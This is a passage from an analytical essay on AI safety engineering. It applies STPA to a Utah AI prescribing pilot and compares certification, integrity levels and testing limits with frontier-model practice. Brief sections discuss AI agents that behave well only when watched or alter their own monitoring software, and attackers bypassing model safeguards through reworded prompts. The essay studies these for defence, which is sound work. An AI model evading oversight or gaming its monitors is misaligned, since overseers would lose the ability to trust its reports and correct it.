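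The figure of 30% is an assumption, but accident investigations support the idea that people check dependable automation less carefully. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car could not recognise the lorry, and the driver did not brake. The investigators found that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation and disengage from driving for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance.

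Organisations can make the same mistake. Leveson describes how the office in charge of the Titan rocket halved its support for monitoring software development and testing because it considered the software, which had caused no problems before, mature and stable. In 1999, an engineer entered a wrong value in the flight software, and the rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. Engineers at the launch site had reported problems with the software, but nobody seems to have taken the reports seriously.

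Reassuring test results also contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed an early touchdown signal as a possible failure. According to JPL's board, the contractor's description of how it had designed and tested the software left the team with no concerns.

This evidence is limited because accident investigators rarely record the occasions when people trusted reliable automation and nothing went wrong. The cases also don't show how far a reviewer's catch rate falls as a model improves, and reading code is a different task from watching a road. The company in the example could measure the effect by slipping known defects into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer finds. It could also add automatic checks, which would catch the same share of a given kind of defect however much the reviewer trusted the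 agent. Both measures depend on studying the system around the agent.

### Dangers that come with the model

The best reason for a law to focus on models is that some dangers barely depend on the surrounding system. If the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot can give expert help with a biological weapon, a customer who gets past its restrictions can obtain that help, and better leaflets or another pharmacist would not prevent it. Stolen weights are an even harder case for the engineers, because no safety engineer will have analysed the system in which a thief runs them.

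The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay summarises the case for model-level safety measures, though it is more sympathetic to their critics. Supporters argue that measures taken during a model's training and release can reduce the risk of misuse in everything later built on it. Some also consider certain outputs harmful in themselves and see the model as the most efficient place to prevent them.

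A law aimed at catastrophe has further reasons to start with the developer's tests of the model. Unlike most customers, the developer can test the model with its safeguards removed. It can also delay the release if the results are bad, whereas nobody can add safeguards to a copy that has already been stolen.

McDermid and colleagues classify these dangers as "particular risks", a traditional engineering term for failures of one part that could have far-reaching consequences. Their main example is an aircraft engine that bursts. Its fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines, so a single event can disable several systems at once. They suggest that the levels of dangerous capability in developers' frameworks are best thought of as particular risks, and that the theft of model weights may be another. They also describe a model's ability to speed up AI research as a possible common cause,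 meaning one underlying condition that could lead to several kinds of harm. This ability could help produce models that are dangerous in other ways, such as by automating cyberattacks.

This reading accepts that some risks need to be analyzed separately from the hazards of any one product. But the comparison with an engine also shows that much analysis would remain, because engineers who know that an engine can burst still have to work out which lines its fragments could cut in a particular aircraft. McDermid and colleagues hold that AI capabilities can also be judged only in context, as with the model that could copy itself but only drew cats.

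That position is persuasive for self-copying but less so for weapons. The setting affects how likely a weapons capability is to cause harm, since knowledge that helps an attacker might also help a vaccine laboratory, and an attacker with instructions still needs materials and equipment. But it has much less effect on whether the capability deserves attention. A developer does not need to know which product a model will go into before treating expert help with a biological weapon as a serious danger.

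When the hazard is theft of a model's weights, the engineers' argument applies to a different system, the developer's own company. Whether an outsider obtains a copy depends on which staff have access, how the company protects its computers and whether anyone would notice a large transfer of data. Tests of the model help show how much damage a thief could do, and so how much protection the weights need, but the company has to examine its own security to learn whether that protection works.

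### When a test of a model is enough

A test of a model comes closest to settling a safety question when it shows that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and still cannot get useful help with a biological weapon. The pharmacy's chatbot, if built on that model, will almost certainly not give customers such help either, and the pharmacy needs no study of its own to know this. The conclusion still depends on assumptions, mainly that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would and that nobody will later improve the model with further training or better tools. McDermid and colleagues question how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands how the model works. Findings of inability will also become rarer as models become more capable.

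If the testers do get useful help, the developer has learned something it needed to know. But the test doesn't show who will have access to the model, whether its filters will stop determined users, or whether staff will notice an attempt in time to intervene, so evidence about the model is rarely enough to assess this kind of danger.

For more ordinary hazards, the value of a model test varies. In the coding example, the company could not judge safety from the agent's error rate without two other numbers. A test of the pharmacy's chatbot against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Finding the hazard required asking what would happen when a parent used the page.

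## How STPA analyses a deployed AI system

Before a system goes into use, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives analysts an orderly way to ask questions like the one about the parent on the pharmacy's page. The standard guide, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), describes four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and build scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. They turn the results into safety constraints, and the organisation can then make someone responsible for each one.

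In October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne treatment without a visit to a doctor. The analysis below illustrates the steps of STPA using public accounts of the pilot. Neither Nolla nor the state took part in the analysis. A real team would interview the people involved and read Nolla's safety protocol, which may already address some of the dangers raised here.

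### The Utah pilot

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such rules for a company that wants to test a new service. Adults who sign up with Nolla answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. Within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI handles only mild to moderate acne and prescribes only medicines applied to the skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, anything else goes to Nolla's clinicians, and patients check in every week.

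Human review decreases over three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

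### Step one: losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the system choose the losses. For this pilot they might agree on three:

- L-1: A patient suffers serious injury or illness.
- L-2: A patient's skin condition goes without effective treatment.
- L-3: The state reaches a wrong conclusion about whether AI prescribing is safe.

Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, told KSL that the pilot aims to assess whether the business model could be beneficial. L-3 is on the list for that reason. The list omits the theft of patients' photographs, which a full analysis would probably include. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down such exclusions.

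Hazards come next, each with the losses it could lead to:

- H-1: A patient has a current prescription for a medicine that their health rules out. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient with some other condition is receiving treatment for acne. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The AI is prescribing with less human review than its results so far justify. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

None of these hazards mentions a component. "The AI misreads a photograph" is a possible cause of H-2, and an analyst who listed it as the hazard might never ask how a patient could get the wrong treatment after a correct reading. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

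Analysts derive a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that no patient may have a current prescription for a medicine that their health rules out. If that constraint is violated, another requires someone to discover the problem and stop the treatment before it causes serious harm. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as having a physician check every prescription, because the designers might later find a better one.

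### Step two: the control structure

The control structure is a map of the system's controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. A command in the map is one that its controller can give, but analysts don't assume that anyone will obey it.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State office and licensing division | Nolla's pilot | Approve the next stage; agree to a change in the protocol; end the pilot | Reports from Nolla |
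| Nolla Health | The AI and the review process | Set the prescribing rules; install a new version of the AI; suspend the AI | Test results, physicians' disagreements, side effects |
| Reviewing physician | The AI's prescriptions | Approve a prescription; stop a treatment | Photographs, patient's answers, the AI's recommendation |
| AI | The patient's treatment | Issue a prescription; renew it; refer the patient to a clinician | Questionnaire, face scan, weekly check-ins |
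| Pharmacist | The supply of medicine | Dispense; question a prescription | The prescription, pharmacy records, any conversation with the patient |
| Patient | Use of the medicine | Start using it; stop using it | Their own skin, the label, Nolla's advice |

The map assumes that the AI can renew prescriptions and that physicians see the same photographs and answers as the AI does.

Analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes during a skid, so it has to detect skids, which requires the speed of the wheels. Similarly, if the AI may prescribe tazarotene, an acne medicine that American labelling rules out in pregnancy, it must have on record whether the patient is pregnant now, so it needs a recent answer to that question.

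Drawing the map can expose weaknesses before the rest of the analysis begins. In this case, the state's regular information comes from the company it supervises. Boyd said that Nolla's monthly reports include information such as the number of patients and any outcomes observed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, officials also expect companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. A 95% rate of agreement with the AI is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree.

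The pharmacist's role is also unclear. Nolla's AI can send a prescription to a local pharmacy, and a pharmacist who has doubts about the prescription needs a person to call. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that another Utah pilot, in which a chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, lets pharmacists escalate cases.

A map can also show where two controllers might conflict. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state office to suspend an earlier pilot, running since January, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the dispute. The office now consults a working group of the board before it approves a proposal, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and KSL reports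 that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. An STPA analyst would count the board's involvement as a repair to the control structure.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

Analysts now take each command and ask how it could produce one of the hazards. The four standard questions also appear in the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*. Could a hazard arise if the controller

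1. does not give the command when it is needed?
2. gives it in the wrong circumstances?
3. gives it too early or too late?
4. stops it too soon or keeps it going too long?

The circumstances are the important part of the answer because the AI is meant to issue prescriptions, and doing so is unsafe only in particular conditions, such as when the patient is pregnant. The map has 15 commands, so the questions produce 60 cases to consider. The table lists eight that lead to a hazard, with a constraint and a possible owner for each.

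| | Unsafe control action | Question | Hazard | Safety constraint | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI prescribes or renews tazarotene when the patient is pregnant | 2 | H-1 | The AI must not prescribe or renew it without a recent answer about pregnancy | Nolla's product lead |
| 2 | The AI does not refer a patient whose rash is not acne | 1 | H-2 | The AI must refer every patient whose rash it cannot confidently identify as acne | Nolla's medical lead |
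| 3 | The AI keeps a treatment going after the patient reports a severe reaction | 4 | H-1 | A report of a severe reaction must block renewal until a physician clears it | Nolla's product lead |
| 4 | A physician approves a prescription before reading the patient's answers | 3 | H-1 | The review screen must not accept an approval until the physician has opened the answers | Nolla's software lead |
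| 5 | A physician stops a wrong treatment a week after it began | 3 | H-1, H-2 | A physician must review higher-risk prescriptions before the patient starts using them | Nolla's medical lead |
| 6 | A pharmacist does not question a prescription that conflicts with the patient's records | 1 | H-1 | Every prescription must name a physician whom the pharmacist can reach | Nolla's medical lead |
| 7 | Nolla installs a new version of the AI and keeps the lighter review | 2 | H-3 | After a significant change, physicians must approve a set number of prescriptions in advance | Nolla's chief executive |
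| 8 | The state approves the next stage before recent patients have had time to report results | 3 | H-3 | The state must wait until every patient counted has completed a set period of follow-up | Director of the state office |

The owner is often not the person who would make the mistake. A tired physician may click "approve" too soon (row 4) but cannot redesign the screen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Nolla therefore answers for the first seven rows, and the analysis divides the work within the organisation. Only the state can act in row 8.

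Row 8 is a real concern for this pilot because acne creams often take two or three months to show their full effect, while the first stage could end after four weeks. Agreement between the AI and physicians shows that the physicians would have prescribed the same thing, not that patients got better. The danger is limited because a physician still reviews every case in the second stage. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also asks applicants for a plan to return to an earlier phase if results get worse.

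Only the first three rows are about commands the AI gives. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The company could learn a good deal about row 2 from such tests, but nothing about rows 4 to 8.

### Step four: loss scenarios

Analysts then ask why each unsafe control action might happen. A controller may misunderstand the situation, or understand it but have poor rules for responding. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots kept pressing. Giving pilots the missing feedback was a better fix than fitting stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

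Analysts also look for ways a safe command can be carried out unsafely. On a planned test, a US Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software, as designed, substituted a missile in a better position, which was live.

*An outdated answer (row 1).* During the third stage, a patient truthfully answers that she is not pregnant, and the AI prescribes tazarotene. Two months later she becomes pregnant. The weekly check-in asks about her skin, which is improving. The AI's record still lists her as not pregnant, so the AI renews the prescription. The medicine comes by post, and she never speaks to a pharmacist. Her case is included in the monthly sample, but the physician sees a healthy patient whose treatment is working and agrees with the AI.

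Everyone in this scenario has behaved reasonably and no component has failed. A second physician would not help, because both would read the same old answer. The remedy is to ask about pregnancy before every renewal, which would be the responsibility of Nolla's product lead. The packet should also state when patients should stop taking the drug and whom they should message. These are modest demands. TechRepublic reports that the AI in the psychiatric pilot must already escalate any change in a patient's pregnancy status.

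*Feedback that arrives too late (rows 2 and 7).* Suppose Nolla has reached the third stage and is treating 2,000 new patients a month. On the first of the month it installs a new version of the AI. This version grades acne better than the old one, but in ten patients it mistakes rosacea for acne. Some acne creams aggravate rosacea, and these patients' faces become redder. They have read that irritation is normal in the first weeks, so they do not report it as a side effect.

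At the end of the month a physician reviews 200 of the 2,000 cases. Each of the ten rosacea cases has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the sample contains one, and the physician agrees with the AI on every other case, the agreement rate is 199 out of 200, or 99.5%, far above the 95% that Nolla needed to reach the third stage. The company then reports to the state that the month went well. By then another 2,000 patients are starting treatment, and perhaps ten of them have rosacea.

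The evidence was visible on the patients' faces from the second week, but it reached a physician weeks later, if at all, and was then obscured in the overall rate that the company and the state saw. Row 7's constraint would shorten the delay, because physicians would see the new version's prescriptions before the patients did. The analysis suggests two more constraints. Physicians should report each misdiagnosis individually, whatever the agreement rate, and the medical lead should own this constraint. The weekly check-in should include a new photograph and a rule for sending worsening cases to a physician, and the product lead should own this one. The existing rule that a physician reviews every side effect could also catch these patients early, but only if the check-in prompts them to mention redness.

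### What older methods take in and what they miss

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what would follow, and how severe, frequent and hard to detect the failure would be. For Nolla's service, they would list a blurred camera, a server outage and a photograph that the AI misreads, and could include human steps such as a physician's review. The method covers such failures thoroughly, and a maintenance team can work directly from the list. But the pregnancy scenario would be hard to enter anywhere, because each part and person did what the design called for.

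Fault tree analysis joins the causes of an unwanted event with "and" and "or". Suppose a wrong prescription reaches a patient only if the AI makes an error (1% of cases), the physician misses it (5%) and the pharmacist misses it too (20%). The tree gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one case in 10,000. This shows Nolla how much each check contributes, but the result is right only if the three mistakes are independent. If all three controllers rely on the same out-of-date answer, they will probably all miss the danger whenever that answer is wrong. Engineers can add such a common cause to the tree once they have thought of it. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have removed the smoke.

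HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which chemical engineers developed for their plants, is the closest of the three to STPA. A team goes through a design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the intended behaviour there, such as the flow in a pipe. Applied to Nolla's flow of information, it could well find the late review. It is weaker where the intended behaviour is itself the problem, because then nothing deviates from the intention. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device worked as intended and disabled them because the ferry was moving, and tow trucks had to clear them.

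Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, in less time and for less money. They developed or teach the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, so this is best read as an informed claim by interested parties. They acknowledge that a control structure does not normally show which parts are physically close together, so engineers who want to know which lines a bursting aircraft engine would cut still need a drawing of the aircraft.

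### Limits and cost

Two teams can analyse the same system and get different results, depending largely on where they draw its boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Another team might have added the supplier of Nolla's underlying model, or left out the state, and then rows 7 and 8 would be different. Defenders can answer that each constraint traces back to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can see where two analyses differ, and that the older methods depend on judgement too. Thomas (2012) worked on automating part of the process in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, and automation should also reduce the variation. Even so, two competent teams might not agree closely enough for a regulator to treat either analysis as definitive.

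STPA also does not estimate probabilities, so it can show how a pregnant patient could keep receiving tazarotene but not how likely that is. Leveson and Thomas reply that such estimates require failures to follow a stable statistical pattern, and that software and people do not fail that way. They rank results by the importance of the losses instead. Some practitioners want more than this, and Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for autonomous work machines, offers optional extensions and covers the risk priority number, a score used in failure modes and effects analysis.

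The reply is more persuasive about invented figures than about measured ones. A regulator needs some idea of the size of the remaining risk to decide whether it is acceptable. Nolla's pilot will give some indication of this, and STPA can help decide what the pilot should count. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 500, or about one in 170.

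Nobody can prove that an STPA, or an analysis by any other method, is complete. Asking the same four questions about every command protects against carelessness, but only for the commands in the control structure. The control structure above doesn't include a younger brother who borrows the cream, so none of its 60 cases concerns him. Analysts can revise the structure when they learn something new during operation. The possibility of gaps is a reason to keep collecting reports after launch and not to present a finished analysis as proof of safety.

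An AI that adapts to its supervisors is harder to analyse with STPA. The second and third steps still work fairly well, because analysts don't assume the AI will obey, and a dangerous command is equally dangerous whether it results from error or deception. The fourth step is less reliable, because analysts can block only the routes to a loss that they think of, and a capable agent might find another. The agent might also behave well whenever someone is likely to be checking, which would distort the feedback that the controllers depend on.

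STPA's users can point out that security engineers already deal with intelligent opponents. The method applies to security as well as safety, and members of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre commented on drafts of the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst can treat any report that passes through the AI as possibly false and require a separate source. The risk of false reports is remote for an AI that chooses among acne creams. It is much more serious for the coding agents that concerned Carlucci and colleagues, because those agents can change the software used to monitor them. An STPA of a company using such agents can show that the known ways to evade supervision have safeguards, but it provides weak evidence that there are no others.

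STPA mainly requires skilled people's time. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, contrasts a short introduction with a full hands-on course of about 40 hours, after which trainees must show on a real system that they meet 25 criteria. The analysis grows with the number of commands, and scenarios take longer to write than tables because someone has to find out how the work is really done.

The best-known use of STPA on commercial software is at Google. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how the engineers who keep the company's services running adopted STAMP, the theory behind STPA, to deal with complex interactions as well as component failures. Training began in 2021 with 40 interested employees, and Google later developed its own course. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, reports that using the method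 at the design stage caught flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein and a colleague explain how the company has adapted the method to make it more practical.

These accounts come from people who like the method and work for a company with many engineers. They are good evidence that STPA is usable on large software systems, but weaker evidence of how much it saves. A pharmacy chain with one chatbot would have far fewer commands to examine, but it probably has no employee who has done the 40 hours of training.

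## How certification derives requirements for parts from the whole system

An STPA produces constraints and names the people responsible for them, but it doesn't determine how dependable each control has to be. Engineers in aviation and industrial control decide that during certification, in which a public authority or an independent assessor accepts a system as safe enough for a stated use. They start from the whole system and set a safety requirement for a valve or a piece of software only after working out what the rest of the system needs from it.

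### From intended use to approval

The details differ between industries, but the order of work is much the same.

1. The manufacturer states what the system is for and its operating limits, such as the weather in which an aircraft may land.
2. Engineers look for hazards and judge how bad the outcome of each could be.
3. A public authority decides how often people should have to tolerate each kind of outcome.
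4. Engineers share out that allowance among the parts. Each part receives an integrity level, a grade of required rigour or reliability that rises with the harm its failure could do.
5. Developers build the parts and collect evidence that each one meets its level.
6. Reviewers who did not do the work check the evidence.
7. The authority approves the system for the stated use and keeps watch on it in service.

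Engineers usually do this analysis more than once. If they add a fire suppression system because fire is a hazard, they then have to ask what happens when that system fails.

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. American rules require such failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calculates the highest acceptable rate from this requirement. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so the rate can be no worse than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

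Engineers then pass the target down to the aircraft's functions. Under the ARP 4754 guideline, they examine every function, judge how critical it is and give it an acceptable failure probability (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Another standard, DO-178, sets levels for the software that carries out each function, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E. The same display software might need level A in the cockpit and level E in a passenger's seat-back screen. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

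### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will crash, but they cannot determine from that estimate what crash rate is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West build much of their argument on his work. Starr observed that people do not simply add up harm. Many would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Someone has to choose how to count harm, and Starr saw experts making such choices themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

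Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risk of routine living. He presented this as advice for public institutions to accept or reject.

Self-driving cars show why the decision is hard to delegate. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and an engineer might reasonably consider a car ten times safer than a human driver a great success. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, thought the public would disagree. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

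In practice, the roles that Starr separates overlap, because a public body needs engineers to explain what is achievable, and at what cost, before it can choose a sensible limit. British regulators therefore treat a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable. Below that limit, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company makes that judgement first and the regulator can challenge it, so engineers and managers still have considerable influence within limits they did not set.

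The American frontier AI laws SB 53 and RAISE define how much harm counts as a catastrophe but, unlike certification, they don't specify how unlikely a developer has to make one.

### What an integrity level asks of a part

The best-known integrity levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Its Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) apply to functions that respond when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. Khlaaf and West reproduce the SIL scale.

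| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

Suppose a factory's ordinary controls let the pressure in a tank rise too high about once every two years, and the regulator will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. The factory must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. If an electronic shutdown system is the only protection, it may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. If the factory also fits a relief valve that fails once in 100 emergencies, the shutdown system only has to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 50, which requires SIL 1. The requirement for the same electronics is lower because the factory depends on them less.

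As with the three checks on Nolla's prescriptions, this calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown system fail independently. A single blocked pipe that disabled both would be a common-cause failure.

Engineers can measure how often a type of valve sticks, but they usually can't measure how often new software will go wrong, so for software the level mainly determines how rigorous the development must be. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A in aviation, developers must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and the tests, and then trace the code back to the requirements. Code that no requirement explains is a certification problem even if it works.

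### How long a test would have to be

This work is necessary because engineers cannot test the finished system for long enough to confirm that it meets aviation's safety target.

Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

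e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the required test time t is about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years. If one of them failed during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Lower standards of proof do not help much. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing even a 50–50 chance of a billion hours without failure requires about 115,000 years of testing. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make testing practical either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took data from six experimental programs, fitted a curve to the improvement after each repair, and extended it to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last fault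 that had to be fixed to reach that target would alone take between about 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing a chatbot can take less time than testing a flight computer. Butler and Finelli's long testing times apply to systems that process several inputs a second. By their formula, a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can try ten times a second, needs about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous answer per million conversations, they need about 3 million conversations without a dangerous answer, which a large company could run.

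Bloomfield and Rushby list the conditions under which the test conversations count as evidence: testers must draw the cases at random from the way people will really use the system, they must judge every result correctly, and the future must resemble the past. The testers of the pharmacy's chatbot would need to know how often parents leave out a child's age, and to mark the chatbot's answer as wrong if it gives the adult dose in those cases. Three million conversations with the wrong mixture of customers would support a precise claim, but the claim would not apply to the real pharmacy.

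### What certification relies on instead

Certifiers need much less testing if they also use what engineers know about the design. Reviewers examine how developers specified and built the system until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, then n hours of testing without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be free of failure. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough for that year, and ten copies of the system could complete it in six weeks. Safe operation in the first year then helps to justify the second, when more aircraft are flying.

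The procedure leaves early passengers with a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby find this acceptable because the estimate is within the tolerable limit from the first day. They also accept the safety researcher Koopman's warning that the procedure is unsound if it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. The warning matters for AI companies, which often release a model to a small group and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This copies the second half of the aviation procedure, but the developers lack the detailed knowledge of the design that justifies the first half.

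Certification also depends on how parts are arranged and on what happens after approval. A commercial aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX from 2019 to 2020.

### Where the chain stops for a general-purpose model

In assessing AI developers' safety frameworks, Bloomfield and Rushby ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how that requirement affects the way engineers must build it, and how much anyone should trust the result.

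The first difficulty with a general-purpose model is defining the system. The developer has a model and the service through which customers reach it, but most of the hazards are in settings the developer has never seen. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build applications must do the early steps of the safety process, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. The pharmacy could do this because it knows that its customers include parents and that a pharmacist is on duty until six.

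The pharmacy could also specify how reliable the system has to be. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about doses a year, and the health regulator will tolerate one dangerous dose a year reaching a customer. If the model gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 100, the software that checks the doses may miss at most one in 10,000 of those mistakes, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the model made a tenth as many mistakes, the checker could miss one in 1,000. If the pharmacy used the same model to write advertisements, the model would need no integrity level, so nobody can calculate a level for the model alone.

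Even for a well-defined use, engineers cannot trace requirements into the model as level A demands, because developers train it on examples instead of writing it line by line from those requirements. European aviation guidance on neural networks, which Zietsman quotes, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Bloomfield and Rushby add that critical systems need different development methods, not just more effort with everyday ones.

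Their preferred remedy is a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does and that engineers can assure in the traditional way. The pharmacy's dose checker is a guard that is easy to assure if it only compares a number with a table for the patient's age. A guard that must recognise whether a long conversation about chemistry is leading towards a weapon probably has to be another AI model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so the guard may fail in the same conversations as the model it guards.

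In early 2025, McDermid and colleagues compared successful attacks with engineering targets of one in a million. More recent tests cited by Levy and Perl measure something slightly different, but their results are still far from such targets. Leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes to the form of the prompt that kept its meaning. If a model's own safeguards fail in 10% of cases, reaching one in a million takes five more safeguards, all independent of one another, that each stop 90% of what gets past the others.

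Such comparisons are rough, because the rates for AI are measured per deliberate attempt, while the engineering targets are set per hour or operation of ordinary use. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack and a tenth of attacks succeed, one conversation in a million ends in a successful attack. That might be tolerable for insults or bad medical advice, but a determined attacker can keep trying, and one success may be enough if the goal is a biological weapon.

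### The dispute over borrowed terms

Khlaaf and West's complaint about borrowed terms covers red-teaming and safety cases as well as "safety". In security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, red-teaming now means probing a model for harmful outputs, which its developer then uses to update the model's safeguards. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering equivalent is stress-testing with extreme inputs, but they say even that cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement unless the system's use is stated.

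The critics are right about what red-teaming can prove. But a team that persuades a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has found a weakness, whatever the model's use. A failed attempt shows much less, since real attackers may try harder. To restore the older meaning of red-teaming, a developer could let the red team attack the whole service, including the staff who answer alerts, and measure how long the staff take to react.

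Khlaaf and West make a more fundamental complaint about safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system meets a target already set. They point out that Google DeepMind's early framework reversed the order by using a safety case to set the target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. They also criticise companies' "affirmative cases", which claim, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it is.

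McDermid and colleagues read DeepMind's document more generously. One of its levels called for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a prescribed figure, which looks strange when a single incident could be a disaster. They suggest this would make sense if an "incident" meant an attempt that triggers one safeguard while others remain in place.

### Replies from those who build safety cases for AI

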